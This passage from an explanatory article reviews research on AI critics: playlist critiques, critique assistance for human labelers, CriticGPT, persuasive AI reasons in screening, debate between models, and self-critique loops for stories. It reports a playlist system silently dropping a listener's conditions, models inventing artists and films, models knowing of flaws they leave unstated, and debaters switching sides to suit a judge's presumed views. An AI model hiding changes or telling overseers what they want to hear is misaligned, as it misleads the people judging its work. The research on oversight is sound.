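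Value is the hardest of the three to measure because it depends on who is listening. Metal fans like distorted guitars, but most classical listeners don't want distortion. A jazz musician may find a model's jazz unoriginal but be impressed by its hip-hop because they have heard much less hip-hop. Surprise varies between listeners for the same reason. The researchers use a person's age and culture to estimate what they have heard, counting everything released since 50 years before their birth plus some classics. A streaming service can estimate this better because it has a record of much of what each person has played.

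### What a critic of recommendations has to know

A model can find many of the faults in a playlist without hearing it, if it has the right information:

| Fault | What the critic compares |
|---|---|
| A broken constraint, such as a piano | The request and the track's instruments |
| Repetition | The tracks with one another |
| A track the listener already knows | The list and the listening history |
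| The wrong mood | The request and the sound, or a reliable description of it |

Wrong or missing data lead to wrong critiques. If the catalogue lists a marimba as a piano, the critic will object to a track that has nothing wrong with it. A listening history is missing songs that a person knows from the radio.

An ordinary program can do some of this checking more reliably than a language model. *Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube Music in which a language model suggests artists for listeners to discover. Some of the artists it suggested, such as "Gavin DeBardeleben", didn't exist. A program now looks up every name in a database and removes those it can't find, along with any artist already in the listener's full history.

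Judging how a whole list fits together is harder. When *SongSage* (2026) tested language models on their understanding of playlists, GPT-4o's first choice was right only 18.94 per cent of the time in its best category, music culture. GPT-4o is now old, so current models may do much better. *Multi-Modal Semantic Expansion with Constrained LLM Reranking for Conversational Music Recommendation* (2026) reports that when language models rank many candidates, an item's position in the input list strongly affects its rank. Shuffling a long playlist and asking again is therefore a useful check on which tracks a model calls weakest.

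### When the listener is the critic

In research on recommender systems, "critiquing" usually means criticism by the user. The system suggests an item, the user says what is wrong with it, and the system tries again. According to *Critiquing-based Modeling of Subjective Preferences* (2021), the first system of this kind was FindMe, which let people browse by criticising examples.

Many recommenders that accept critiques treat them as strict limits. If someone says a plane ticket is too expensive, it makes no sense to show them more expensive ones. A request like "Like this, but calmer" is harder to apply because calmness has no agreed scale. *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation* (2021) calls such qualities "soft attributes" and tries to measure how strongly each one applies to an item. Music systems often use a rough substitute, such as a streaming service's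 tempo and energy values for a song.

*MusicBot* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2019) tested a chatbot with 45 people, who used it to find five songs for a subway ride and five for a friend's birthday party. In one version, people wrote their own critiques, such as "I need lower energy." In the other, they could also press a button to have the chatbot suggest a critique. The chatbot looked for common differences between the current song and all the other candidates, then suggested a critique that suited the listener's apparent taste, such as asking for English songs that are more energetic and easier to dance to. The listener could accept the suggestion or ask for another.

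As with a model's critique of a story, the listener decides whether a suggested critique matters. Suggested critiques also led to songs people liked more often than critiques people wrote themselves. In the version that offered both kinds, listeners accepted 45 songs for every 100 suggested critiques and 28 for every 100 of their own. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people chose when to ask for a suggestion and could reject any they didn't like.

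People also took longer when suggestions were available, averaging 7.0 minutes compared with 5.4 when they could only write their own critiques, and they felt that finding a song took more effort. Jin and colleagues think the longer sessions may be a sign of engagement, but someone who just wants music for the subway may see them as a drawback. People who preferred to write their own critiques wanted more control. Those who preferred suggestions said they sometimes didn't know what they wanted to hear, or got tired of putting critiques together.

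*Critiquing for Music Exploration in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Cai, Jin and Chen, 2021) compared three chatbots. One suggested changes close to the listener's taste, another suggested changes that would add variety, eventually by moving to a new genre, and the third relied on the listener's own critiques. Each of the 107 participants used one chatbot to build a playlist of 20 songs.

On a scale from 1 to 7, listeners rated the variety-seeking chatbot 5.25 for diversity, compared with 4.40 for the chatbot without suggestions. The taste-based chatbot scored 5.22 for pleasant discoveries, compared with 4.26. But the finished playlists hardly differed. People gave their chosen songs about 4.3 stars out of 5 with all three chatbots, and the number of new genres didn't differ significantly.

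### When a language model criticises the recommendations

More recent systems have a model find the faults before the listener sees the list. *Melo* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes playlists from written requests on the Chinese service NetEase Cloud Music. After the system searches for tracks, a language model checks whether there are enough of them and whether they cover the request. If either check fails, the model writes down the likely cause and suggests a change, and the system searches again, at most twice.

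For the request "niche Icelandic post-punk", the first search found 3 tracks. The model criticized the limits on both place and genre as too tight. It suggested including the other Nordic countries and alternative rock, and adding a search for a cold Icelandic atmosphere. The second search found 42 tracks, from which Melo made a playlist of 15.

The critique made the list longer by relaxing what the listener had asked for. In another case, someone asked for slow Mongolian-language rock from the 1960s sung by women. No tracks matched, so Melo produced 20 tracks of Mongolian-flavoured rock, dropping the decade, the language, the female singers and the slow tempo without telling the listener. Wang and colleagues argue that a playable list on roughly the right theme is more useful than an empty one. That's reasonable, but the system should tell listeners which conditions it dropped, because only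 they know which ones mattered.

The researchers ran 298 test requests three times each. The critique step triggered another search in 5.8 per cent of runs, or about 50. In 59 per cent of those, the model eventually rated the new results good enough to use. People checked these successes and found that 77 per cent still met the main condition of the request. The step therefore succeeded and kept the main condition in about 46 per cent of the runs that needed another search. It added about 16 seconds to the typical wait.

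Melo's developers also ran a month-long trial with about a million users. People with access to the new playlist maker used playlists more, but the trial tested the whole product, so it can't show whether the critiques helped.

Liu and colleagues at YouTube Music used critiques to improve the prompt for all listeners at once. One model suggested artists, and a second, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored them from 1 to 5. For any score below 3, the second model explained what was wrong and named one to three better choices. The developers looked for patterns in these critiques and found that some artists didn't match the style, some sang in the wrong language, and some weren't musicians at all, including a film director. They then rewrote the prompt, for example by telling the first model to sort artists by language before comparing their styles.

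The share of sampled groups of suggestions that passed rose from 64.8 to 74.4 per cent. But the same model wrote the critiques and did the scoring, so part of the gain could come from fitting the prompt to what that model scores highly. In a trial with real listeners, the finished system increased use of YouTube Music's discovery features by 22.43 per cent. The trial tested the whole system, including the explanations that listeners saw with each recommendation.

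The closest example of critiques fitted to one person comes from recommending films and books. In *Enhance Large Language Models as Recommendation Systems with Collaborative Filtering*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model suggest ten films to a user. A separate critic, trained on the ratings of thousands of people, predicted how the user would rate each film, and the language model then revised its list. The critic's predictions relied on the assumption that people who have agreed in the past will probably agree again. The critic gave only predicted ratings, so the language model had to infer why a film had scored badly.

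In the paper's example, the user's ratings were available for five of the first ten films and averaged 3.6 out of 5. For four films on the revised list, they averaged 4.6. But the revised list also included "Twin Peaks: Fire Walker Stunt Double (2015)", which isn't a real film. The critic predicted that the user would give it 3.0 but didn't check whether it existed, so a system like this also needs a lookup like YouTube Music's.

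Other systems use criticism at different stages. *rEDMRec* (2026) describes an earlier system, R4ec, in which one model infers a user's preferences and another reviews those inferences before the system recommends anything. In *Self-EvolveRec* (2026), simulated users explain why recommendations didn't suit them, and a model uses their complaints to diagnose problems with the whole recommender.

There is little evidence that a language model's critiques improve music recommendations. None of these studies asked listeners to compare a playlist revised after a critique with one that the same system had revised without a critique. There is better evidence that critiques of songs are accurate, but that research doesn't involve an individual listener's request.

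### Four critiques of one playlist

In an invented example, Ana and Ben share a streaming account. Each asks for an hour of unfamiliar instrumental music without piano, and each gets the same list:

| Track | Music | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solo cello | 5 |
| 2 | Two guitars | 4 |
| 3 | Synthesizer drone | 6 |
| 4 | String quartet | 5 |
| 5 | Harp and flute | 4 |
| 6 | Cello and piano | 5 |
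| 7 | Marimbas | 5 |
| 8 | Synthesizer drone, same artist as track 3 | 7 |
| 9 | Loud brass band | 4 |
| 10 | Solo guitar | 4 |
| 11 | Synthesizer drone, same artist as track 3 | 6 |
| 12 | Oud and drums | 5 |

The tracks add up to exactly 60 minutes. A critic with access to the request, the account's history and the track data makes four comments, and Ana and Ben answer each one:

| Critique | Main kind of claim | Ana's answer | Ben's answer |
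|---|---|---|---|
| Track 6 has a piano in it. | Factual | Yes, remove it | Yes, remove it |
| You already know track 10, which you have played 31 times. | Factual | No, that was Ben | Yes, remove it |
| Track 9 breaks the mood between two quiet tracks. | Craft | Yes, move it to the end | No, it wakes me up |
| The three drones by one artist are dull. | Taste | No, they are my favourites | Yes, remove them |

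Anyone can verify the first critique, because the request ruled out piano and there is one in track 6. The second is also factual, but it is true of Ben and not Ana, and we can't tell from the account's history which of them was listening. The third relies on the convention that a playlist should change mood gradually, which Ana accepts and Ben doesn't. The fourth is partly factual, since one artist did make all three drones, but whether they are dull depends on the listener.

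Ana's next list loses only track 6. The brass band moves to the end, and a five-minute drone by a new artist fills the gap. Ben's list loses tracks 3, 6, 8, 10 and 11, which together last 28 minutes. Seven lively four-minute tracks replace them, so he gets 14 tracks instead of 12. Both lists still last an hour and now fit the request better, although Ana and Ben disagree about three of the four critiques.

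The system should treat Ana's answers differently when it looks for her new track. Cai and colleagues' chatbot takes account of both a song's predicted appeal and the share of the listener's earlier critiques that it satisfies. Suppose a system simply adds the two, and that Ana's answers amount to two wishes, no piano and more drones:

| Candidate | Predicted appeal | Share of wishes met | Total |
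|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with soft piano | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| Drone for bowed strings | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

The drone track with piano ranks first, even though Ana ruled out piano twice. To avoid this, the system should remove every track that breaks a factual condition before ranking the rest by taste. If no tracks are left, it should ask Ana which condition to relax.

Her answers may also differ in how long they apply. She asked for no piano in this hour, but she may want a piano sonata tomorrow. Her liking for drones is more likely to last, so the system could reasonably remember it.

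## Showing critiques to human judges

Ana could reject a comment about her playlist because she knew what she liked. People who judge other people's work, such as competition readers or the labelers who compare summaries, have less information and often less time. A critic could help them notice real faults, but it could also lead them to see faults that aren't there. Researchers can tell the two effects apart by damaging some of the work on purpose, then comparing judges who see critiques with judges who don't.

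### Eight critiques beside each summary

Saunders and colleagues gave each labeler a passage of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, a question about it and a summary that answered the question. Labelers had to write as many different critiques of the summary as they could think of, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. They had no time limit.

Half of the labelers worked alone. The others saw eight critiques from OpenAI's best critic, minus any duplicates, listed with the most promising first. Each critique had a helpfulness score next to it, which was the model's own estimate of whether the critique was worth keeping. Labelers could click a button to copy a critique into their list and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3 per cent of the ones they used.

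Each question came with three summaries:

- one by the model
- one by a labeler who tried to answer well
- one by the same labeler, written to mislead, with a flaw that was hard to detect

Showing each summary with and without help makes six combinations. Six labelers who hadn't seen the passage before took one each, so nobody's memory of one summary could affect their judgement of another.

Labelers with help found about 50 per cent more critiques than labelers without it. They criticised 78 per cent of the model's summaries, compared with 54 per cent, and gave the model's summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. They spent slightly longer on the task, mainly because they had more to write down. Most of the extra critiques were about minor faults or missing information, but labelers also found more major faults and more inaccuracies.

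Assisted labelers used about as many model critiques as unassisted labelers found in total. For every 10 critiques from someone working alone, someone with help had about 15, roughly 10 from the model and 5 of their own. Some of the drop in people's own critiques is harmless, because nobody needs to write a critique that is already on the page. But people given a list may also search less, and so be more likely to miss whatever the model missed. For example, a reader who began with Claude's comments on El Hajj's novel might also have overlooked the relationship between the two leads.

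### Sharper or only harsher?

Labelers may have given lower ratings because the critiques showed them faults they would have missed, or because a page of complaints would make any summary look worse.

The misleading summaries help to separate these explanations. The person who wrote each one also wrote a critique describing its flaw, and later checked whether other labelers had found that flaw and whether each of their critiques was valid. One misleading summary, answering a question about what happened to Yafa in the winter of 1990, said that soldiers came to take her mother. They actually took her father, and a labeler can't find that mistake just by being more critical.

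| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid critiques that were also novel | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Both percentages for the planted flaw have a standard error of 5 points, which measures how much they would vary by chance. The gain of 18 points is about two and a half times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be luck:

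18 / √(5² + 5²) ≈ 2.5

The share of valid critiques barely changed when labelers had help, which is good evidence that the help let them see more flaws. If the critiques they were shown had only made them harsher, many of their extra complaints would probably have been wrong, and the share would have fallen.

However, labelers with help also made more invalid critiques, because they wrote more critiques and about the same share were valid. Without help, they made about 0.62 / 0.73 = 0.85 critiques per summary, of which 0.23 were invalid. With help, they made about 0.96 / 0.71 = 1.35, of which 0.39 were invalid. The increase in novel critiques, from 0.18 to 0.24, is smaller than its standard error. The experiment therefore gives much better evidence that critics help people find planted flaws than that they help people find unplanned ones.

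The check also can't show that the lower ratings were fair. The ratings of 5.6 and 4.9 are for the model's summaries, while the planted flaws were in the misleading ones. Every misleading summary had a flaw, so the check couldn't measure how critiques affect labelers' opinion of a flawless summary. The critic always had to write something, so a labeler would have seen a list of complaints even about a perfect summary, although low helpfulness scores might have been a warning.

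### How to run the same test on stories

A *randomised trial* assigns people to groups by chance, so that the groups differ only by luck and by whatever the researchers change. For fiction, it could work like this:

1. The researchers choose stories that several readers consider finished.
2. They copy each story, plant one flaw in the copy and write down what it is.
3. They randomly give each reader either the original or the damaged copy, with or without a critic's comments.
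4. Each reader rates the story and lists the faults they believe it has.
5. Someone who doesn't know which readers had help checks the lists for the planted flaw and for false claims.

The originals are there to measure the harm that misleading critiques do to good work. If critiques make readers more discerning, they should lower the ratings of damaged copies more than those of the originals:

gain in discernment = fall for damaged copies − fall for originals

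Here are invented results for two critics:

| Critic and version of the story | Rating without critiques | Rating with critiques | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1, originals | 5.5 | 5.4 | 0.1 |
| Critic 1, damaged copies | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Critic 2, originals | 5.5 | 4.7 | 0.8 |
| Critic 2, damaged copies | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 |

Critic 1 improves discernment by 0.7 points, while Critic 2 doesn't improve it at all, because readers of its critiques mark down every story by the same amount. The two critics would look equally good in a test that used only damaged copies.

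Such a trial is practical for short stories. If critiques helped readers find planted flaws as much as they helped Saunders and colleagues' labelers, researchers would need about 110 readings of damaged copies in each of the two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. An equal number of readings of the originals would bring the total to 440. At 20 minutes for a story of 5,000 words, the reading would take about 150 hours. Researchers would need more readings if each person read several stories, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

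The researchers could also give some readers false critiques on purpose, such as a claim that a consistent story contradicts itself. Readers who accept false critiques as often as true ones aren't checking them against the story.

A trial on matters of taste needs a different measure, because there is no agreed flaw to find. For the explained ending that reader A relies on and reader B dislikes, researchers could first ask people how they feel about explained endings in other stories, then show half of them a critique of this one. If readers like B lower their ratings and readers like A say the ending doesn't bother them, the critique has helped each group apply its own taste. If A's rating falls as far as B's, the critic may have passed its taste on to A, or A may have noticed something they really do dislike, so the researchers should ask again a few weeks later without the critique.

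### How many comments to show

Readers will also accept or reject different comments depending on how many they get. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, measured this with CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 trained to find bugs in code. Contractors planted bugs in programs written by ChatGPT and explained each one. To keep the bugs subtle, the researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented bugs and nitpicks. CriticGPT is now old, but the same problem applies to any list of critiques.

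A single score for quality hides this trade-off. For example, one critique might describe a serious bug correctly and add a false claim, while another makes two trivial complaints that are both true. McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors rate several things separately, each from 1 to 7:

- whether the critique covered all the clear and severe problems
- whether it caught the planted bug
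- whether it included invented bugs or nitpicks
- how helpful it was overall

Contractors saw four critiques of the same program side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. They agreed more about the critiques when they also had a description of a known bug, which is another reason to plant flaws.

To adjust the balance, the researchers generated many possible critiques of each program and had a computer choose among them. Each comment in a critique is attached to a quoted piece of code, so counting the quotations gives a measure of length:

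score = reward model's score + length bonus × number of quotations

Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to a critique with two quotations and 0.4 to one with six. With a length bonus of 0.1 per quotation, the short critique scores higher, 1.2 to 1.0. With a bonus of 0.2, the long one scores higher, 1.6 to 1.4. The researchers tried four settings and used one that produced four quotations on average.

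The best setting depends on who will read the comments. A novelist who knows the book may find ten comments useful even if three are wrong, but a film producer who hasn't read the script would do better with fewer, more reliable comments.

People can also filter the list themselves. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. Their final critiques were more complete than those of contractors working alone, and had fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. But these contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, and they could run the code to check a comment. Contractors writing critiques spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. Few people spend that long checking comments on a short story, and they can't run a story to check a comment.

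### When the comments argue for a verdict

Judges are easier to persuade when they have nothing to check a comment against. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage* with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for ventures with a social purpose. In 2024, 72 experts and 156 other screeners, mostly business students, decided whether each of 48 real proposals for making health care fairer should go through to the next round.

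MIT Solve's staff treat three of the criteria as objective: whether the proposal has at least a prototype, whether it addresses the competition's question, and whether it relies on technology. They treat the other two as subjective: whether the application is complete, appropriate and understandable, and whether it is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

GPT-4 recommended a pass or a fail on each criterion and wrote about 200 words of reasons. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with the recommendations alone, or with the recommendations and the reasons. They had two and a half minutes per proposal, timed by a clock on the screen. The table shows how often they passed a proposal.

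| GPT-4's recommendation | Without AI | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Fail on objective criteria | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria, adding its reasons made no significant difference to the screeners' decisions. On subjective criteria, a recommendation to fail lowered the pass rate by 20.3 percentage points without reasons and by 31.8 with them. Screeners working without AI had passed about three-quarters of these proposals, so the reasons were most persuasive where people had disagreed with GPT-4 most. Experts were no more resistant to recommendations to fail than other screeners.

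A likely explanation is that screeners can check an application for a prototype whether or not GPT-4 gives reasons. They can't look up whether a proposal is "good enough to deserve a reviewer's time", so a fluent paragraph can sway them. Records of mouse clicks fit this explanation. When GPT-4 gave reasons for failing a proposal on objective criteria, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, but the researchers found no such pattern for subjective criteria. Screeners chose how much to click, though, so the clicks don't prove that looking harder changed their minds.

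Following GPT-4's advice could still have been the right decision. The researchers compared the screeners' choices with expert ratings, but the results differ between versions of the study. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, screeners who saw recommendations without reasons chose better proposals than those who also saw reasons and those who had no AI. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reported that both groups with AI did better than the group without it, and that adding reasons didn't improve decisions. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a newer version of the study found that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. The reasons also led screeners to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have passed.

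In all three versions, giving reasons made screeners more likely to follow a recommendation, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendation alone. The experts on the panel could all have missed the same things, but if the reasons had helped screeners judge for themselves, their decisions would probably have moved closer to the experts'.

The reasons in this experiment all supported a verdict. Saunders and colleagues' labelers instead saw separate comments, with no overall verdict on the summary, and could use some and ignore others. That may be why critiques helped them. But they also had the passage, which made their task easier to check, and neither experiment can show which difference mattered more.

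Until someone tests this on stories, it seems safer to show readers separate comments with quotations and leave out the overall score. Some of the screeners also suggested in interviews that people should form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Lane and colleagues point out that this would take more time and effort.

### Following advice that is wrong

Giving reasons for advice can increase people's trust in it, whether the advice is good or bad. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a short table of facts about the person and GPT-4o's prediction. Some also saw reasons for the prediction, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

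People who were shown reasons for a prediction followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy didn't measurably change. Reasons written in the more persuasive styles may also have made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones, although that result comes from an exploratory analysis.

Whether extra trust helps depends on how often the adviser is right. Let q be the share of predictions that are right, and suppose that reasons make people follow all predictions more often by the same amount, d. With two possible answers, accuracy changes by:

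qd − (1 − q)d = (2q − 1)d

If people follow an adviser 5 points more often, their accuracy falls by 2 points when the adviser is right 30 per cent of the time and rises by 2 points when it is right 70 per cent of the time, a gain that is hard to detect in an experiment. A critic of stories may be right about most of the faults it reports in rough drafts but wrong about most of those it reports in finished work. The latter is probably true of critics that suggest changes to nearly every sound story. Equally persuasive comments would then help readers of the drafts but mislead readers of the finished stories.

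There is some evidence that fluent reasons also make mistakes harder to catch, but it is weaker than it first looked. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2 per cent of an AI's mistakes when it explained its answers, and 37.5 per cent when it gave only the probability that its answer was right. The researchers first called this a "persuasion paradox", but in August 2026 they published a revision without the phrase, reporting that the differences between the forms of help they compared were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). They concluded that no single form of support works best for every task.

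Telling judges to ignore critiques is a poor remedy for false ones, because the judges would lose the true ones as well. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim about a piece of work could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence, but that suppressing the influence of such claims also removed helpful corrections. The paper recommends counting both harmful and helpful changes of verdict. A trial with human readers should do the same, by recording how many readers a critique misleads and how many it helps to correct a mistake.

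### Letting another model answer the critic

Another way to protect readers is to have a second model argue back. In a *debate*, two models defend opposite answers to a question and a judge picks one. Researchers often compare this with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. Showing a judge one model's critique without a rebuttal is closer to consultancy than to debate.

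In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 507 people, who judged claims about little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the basic version, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be chance.

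People in the debate group started with more wrong answers, so they had more room to improve, and about four in ten were still wrong afterwards. Even so, the result suggests that hearing the other side can protect people from one-sided advice. AI judges didn't benefit as reliably. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent. That fall could be due to chance.

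One model could critique a passage from a story and another could defend it. If the critic objects that three sentences in a row begin with "They", the defender might answer that the repetition suits a story for small children. The reader would then have reasons both to change the sentences and to keep them. But Carro and colleagues used questions that had correct answers, and there may be no correct answer about whether to change the sentences.

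*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on questions without an answer key. It used 145 moral dilemmas and disputed matters of opinion, such as whether very capable AI is a threat to humanity. Four models took turns as debaters, and a fifth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was the judge.

The judge usually chose the same side of a question, regardless of who argued for it. Its choices on the same question agreed about 85 per cent of the time across debates and 78 per cent across consultancies. The researchers think its existing views probably played a large part. If people behaved the same way, debate would do little to settle arguments about taste, but it would also leave readers' tastes mostly unchanged. The study had no human judges, so it can't show whether people would behave this way.

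When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. If a critic and a defender debate a story, a reader who always sees the defence last might leave too many faults in the story, so the order should vary at random.

The debaters also adapted to their audience. When researchers told a model before a debate that the judge was the kind of person who would disagree with its usual view, the model often chose to argue for the judge's presumed side instead. A critic given a reader's tastes could do something similar. If it is told that B hates explained endings, it may criticise a story for explaining too much even when the ending explains very little, because B is likely to agree.

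Finally, debaters won more often when they defended the view they usually held, but when GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated those for the opposite view as clearer and more relevant. A high score for a critique therefore doesn't show how much it will sway readers.

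## Having a model critique and revise its own work

Many writers ask the same model to write a draft, criticize it and then improve it. If the model can detect a rushed ending, why did it write one?

Saunders and colleagues argue that criticising a poor plot is easier than writing a good story, because a critic only has to find one bad choice among the hundreds a writer has to get right. Criticism is probably also easier because the model can read the whole draft, whereas it had to write the opening before there was an ending. *QUIET* (2026), a test of story writing, relies on the same difference between judging and writing. A model that can pick the best continuation of a story may not be able to write one as good, just as a skilled literary critic doesn't necessarily write good fiction.

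The reverse can also be true. A model might write convincing dialogue and have nothing useful to say about why another line falls flat.

In the 2022 experiments, larger models were better at finding faults in their own summaries, even though those summaries had fewer faults to find. Labelers found nothing to criticize in fewer than 15 per cent of the weakest model's summaries and in more than 30 per cent of the strongest model's. The pattern was less consistent on the practice tasks, such as addition, and Saunders and colleagues don't claim that larger models will always be better at criticizing their own work.

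### Draft, critique, select, revise

Their loop has five steps:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It writes several critiques of the draft.
3. It gives each critique a helpfulness score and keeps the one with the highest.
4. It revises the draft with that critique in view.
5. It gives the draft and the revision a *flaw score*, which is its estimate of the probability that a text has a flaw, and keeps the version with the lower score.

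*Best-of-N* means generating N candidates and keeping the one with the best score. Step 5 is for drafts that were already good, since revising them could make them worse.

Labelers then compared the final summaries with the first drafts. Revising with a critique appeared to work better than revising without one only when the model could choose from several critiques, and having more to choose from helped. Small models gained little or nothing from either kind of revision. When the researchers removed step 5, the model had to accept its revision, and small models did exceptionally badly with critiques.

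Writing and scoring many critiques takes computing time, which a model could spend in other ways:

| Method | What the model writes | What it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Revise with a critique | Eight critiques, then one revision | The most helpful critique |
| Start again | Eight new summaries | The summary with the lowest flaw score |
| Revise without a critique | Eight revisions of one draft | The revision with the lowest flaw score |

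The first two methods did about equally well, and the third may have done better than both, though the results were noisy. Saunders and colleagues were mildly surprised that revising did as well as starting again, because a poor draft can limit its revision. A writer who only wants a better text could therefore ask for eight improved versions and pick one. But a critique lets the writer see the reason for a change and reject it.

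### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't name

A critique can't help with a flaw that the critic never mentions. To find out how often this happens, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities. The model writes two drafts, and the researchers choose between them in a different way for each ability:

| Ability | How the researchers choose a draft |
|---|---|
| Generating (G) | At random |
| Discriminating (D) | By the model's flaw score |
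| Critiquing (C) | The model critiques both drafts, and a person judges which has the less serious valid critique |

One of their measures is how often people prefer the chosen draft to a single draft from the same model. Random choice wins half the time. Even a perfect choice between two drafts wins at most 75 per cent of the time, because the single draft is one of the two. Half the time it is already the better draft, so the comparison is a tie and counts as half a win. The other half of the time, the chosen draft wins:

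½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75

With N drafts, the single draft has a 1/N chance of being the best, so the limit is 1 − 1/(2N), or about 94 per cent for eight drafts. If the best of two drafts were instead compared with a fresh third draft, the limit would be only two-thirds, because each of the three is equally likely to be the best.

The gaps are differences between these win rates. Suppose that G is 50 per cent, D is 62 and C is 57:

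- The generator–discriminator gap is D − G = 12 points. It measures how well the model can tell its better drafts from its worse ones.
- The generator–critique gap is C − G = 7 points. It measures how much the model's critiques help a person choose.
- The critique–discriminator gap is D − C = 5 points. It suggests that the flaw score responds to something the critiques leave out.

For summaries, all three gaps were positive in the real experiment, and the critique–discriminator gap didn't shrink as models got larger. Giving people eight critiques of each draft worked better than giving them one, but still seemed to work less well than using the flaw score. The researchers conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into words.

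Part of the gap may arise because the flaw score responds to clues that aren't flaws, such as the writing style of a labeler who often makes mistakes. A critic could hardly offer such clues as criticisms.

On addition and reading questions, critiques did better than the flaw score, partly because a program checked every critique. The model could therefore suggest doubtful critiques without doing harm when they were wrong. A writer who checks each comment against the story can also let the model suggest doubtful ones.

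Saunders and colleagues didn't measure the gaps for fiction. A simple precaution is to ask the model which of two drafts is better, as well as what is wrong with each. If it consistently picks the second but finds nothing wrong with the first, the first is worth rereading.

### Telling honest summaries from misleading ones

In another test, the model, rather than a person, had to tell which of two summaries by the same labeler was honest and which was misleading. It could compare the summaries' flaw scores, or it could write N critiques of each and treat the summary whose best critique scored higher as the misleading one.

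More critiques made the second method more accurate, but it never matched the flaw score and seemed to level off. This may be because the helpfulness score estimates whether a complaint is legitimate, not how much it matters. In two of the published samples, the model gave 0.73 to a comment that "principals" should be "principles" and 0.78 to a comment that the source never said a Navy ship was moving people away from coronavirus hotspots. Labelers accepted both comments, but a spelling mistake should count much less than a false claim.

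A loop that revises stories would have the same weakness, because the critique most likely to be valid may concern a trivial fault. Saunders and colleagues suggest training a separate score for severity.

### Five rounds on a children's story

More recent experiments have applied the loop to fiction. Valdivia and Burelli (2026), in *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models*, used a board game in which children aged three to six choose tiles for a character, a place, a mood, an object and an activity. A small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, writes a story from the tiles. An editor model scores the story and explains the score, and the first model tries again.

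Valdivia and Burelli tested five editors, including the writer itself. The table shows each editor's average score out of 100 for the first draft and four revisions.

| Editor | Draft | 1st revision | 2nd revision | 3rd revision | 4th revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion (also the writer) | 74 | 82 | 86 | 88 | 91 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 79 | 82 | 83 | 85 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 65 | 79 | 85 | 87 | 89 |
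| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 74 | 81 | 84 | 85 | 86 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 75 | 81 | 84 | 85 | 86 |

Every editor's scores rose in every round, and the first revision brought the largest gain. But the scores are weak evidence of how good the stories were, because the five editors' averages for the same first drafts ranged from 65 to 79. Three of the editors each recorded a total gain smaller than that 14-point difference.

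The prompts could also have raised the scores. From the first revision on, the editor's prompt included the earlier story, the editor's earlier critique and a question about whether the new story was an improvement. A model may answer yes just because the story is presented as a revision. The researchers could check this by resubmitting the unchanged draft as a "revision" and seeing whether its score rises.

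The model that edited its own work gave the highest final score. This may reflect favouritism, although its score for the first drafts was typical and Llama's scores rose more. Two professional writers and one of the game's designers also reviewed the stories and thought the loop made them more coherent and more faithful to the tiles. Their review was small and preliminary, but it is better evidence of improvement than the editors' scores.

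### Critiques from other writers

In *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model, each with its own persona, such as a "Futuristic Writer", write science-fiction stories of about 300 words. They critique one another's first drafts and then revise without seeing the others' revisions, because the researchers expected that writers who kept reading one another's new versions would start to write alike.

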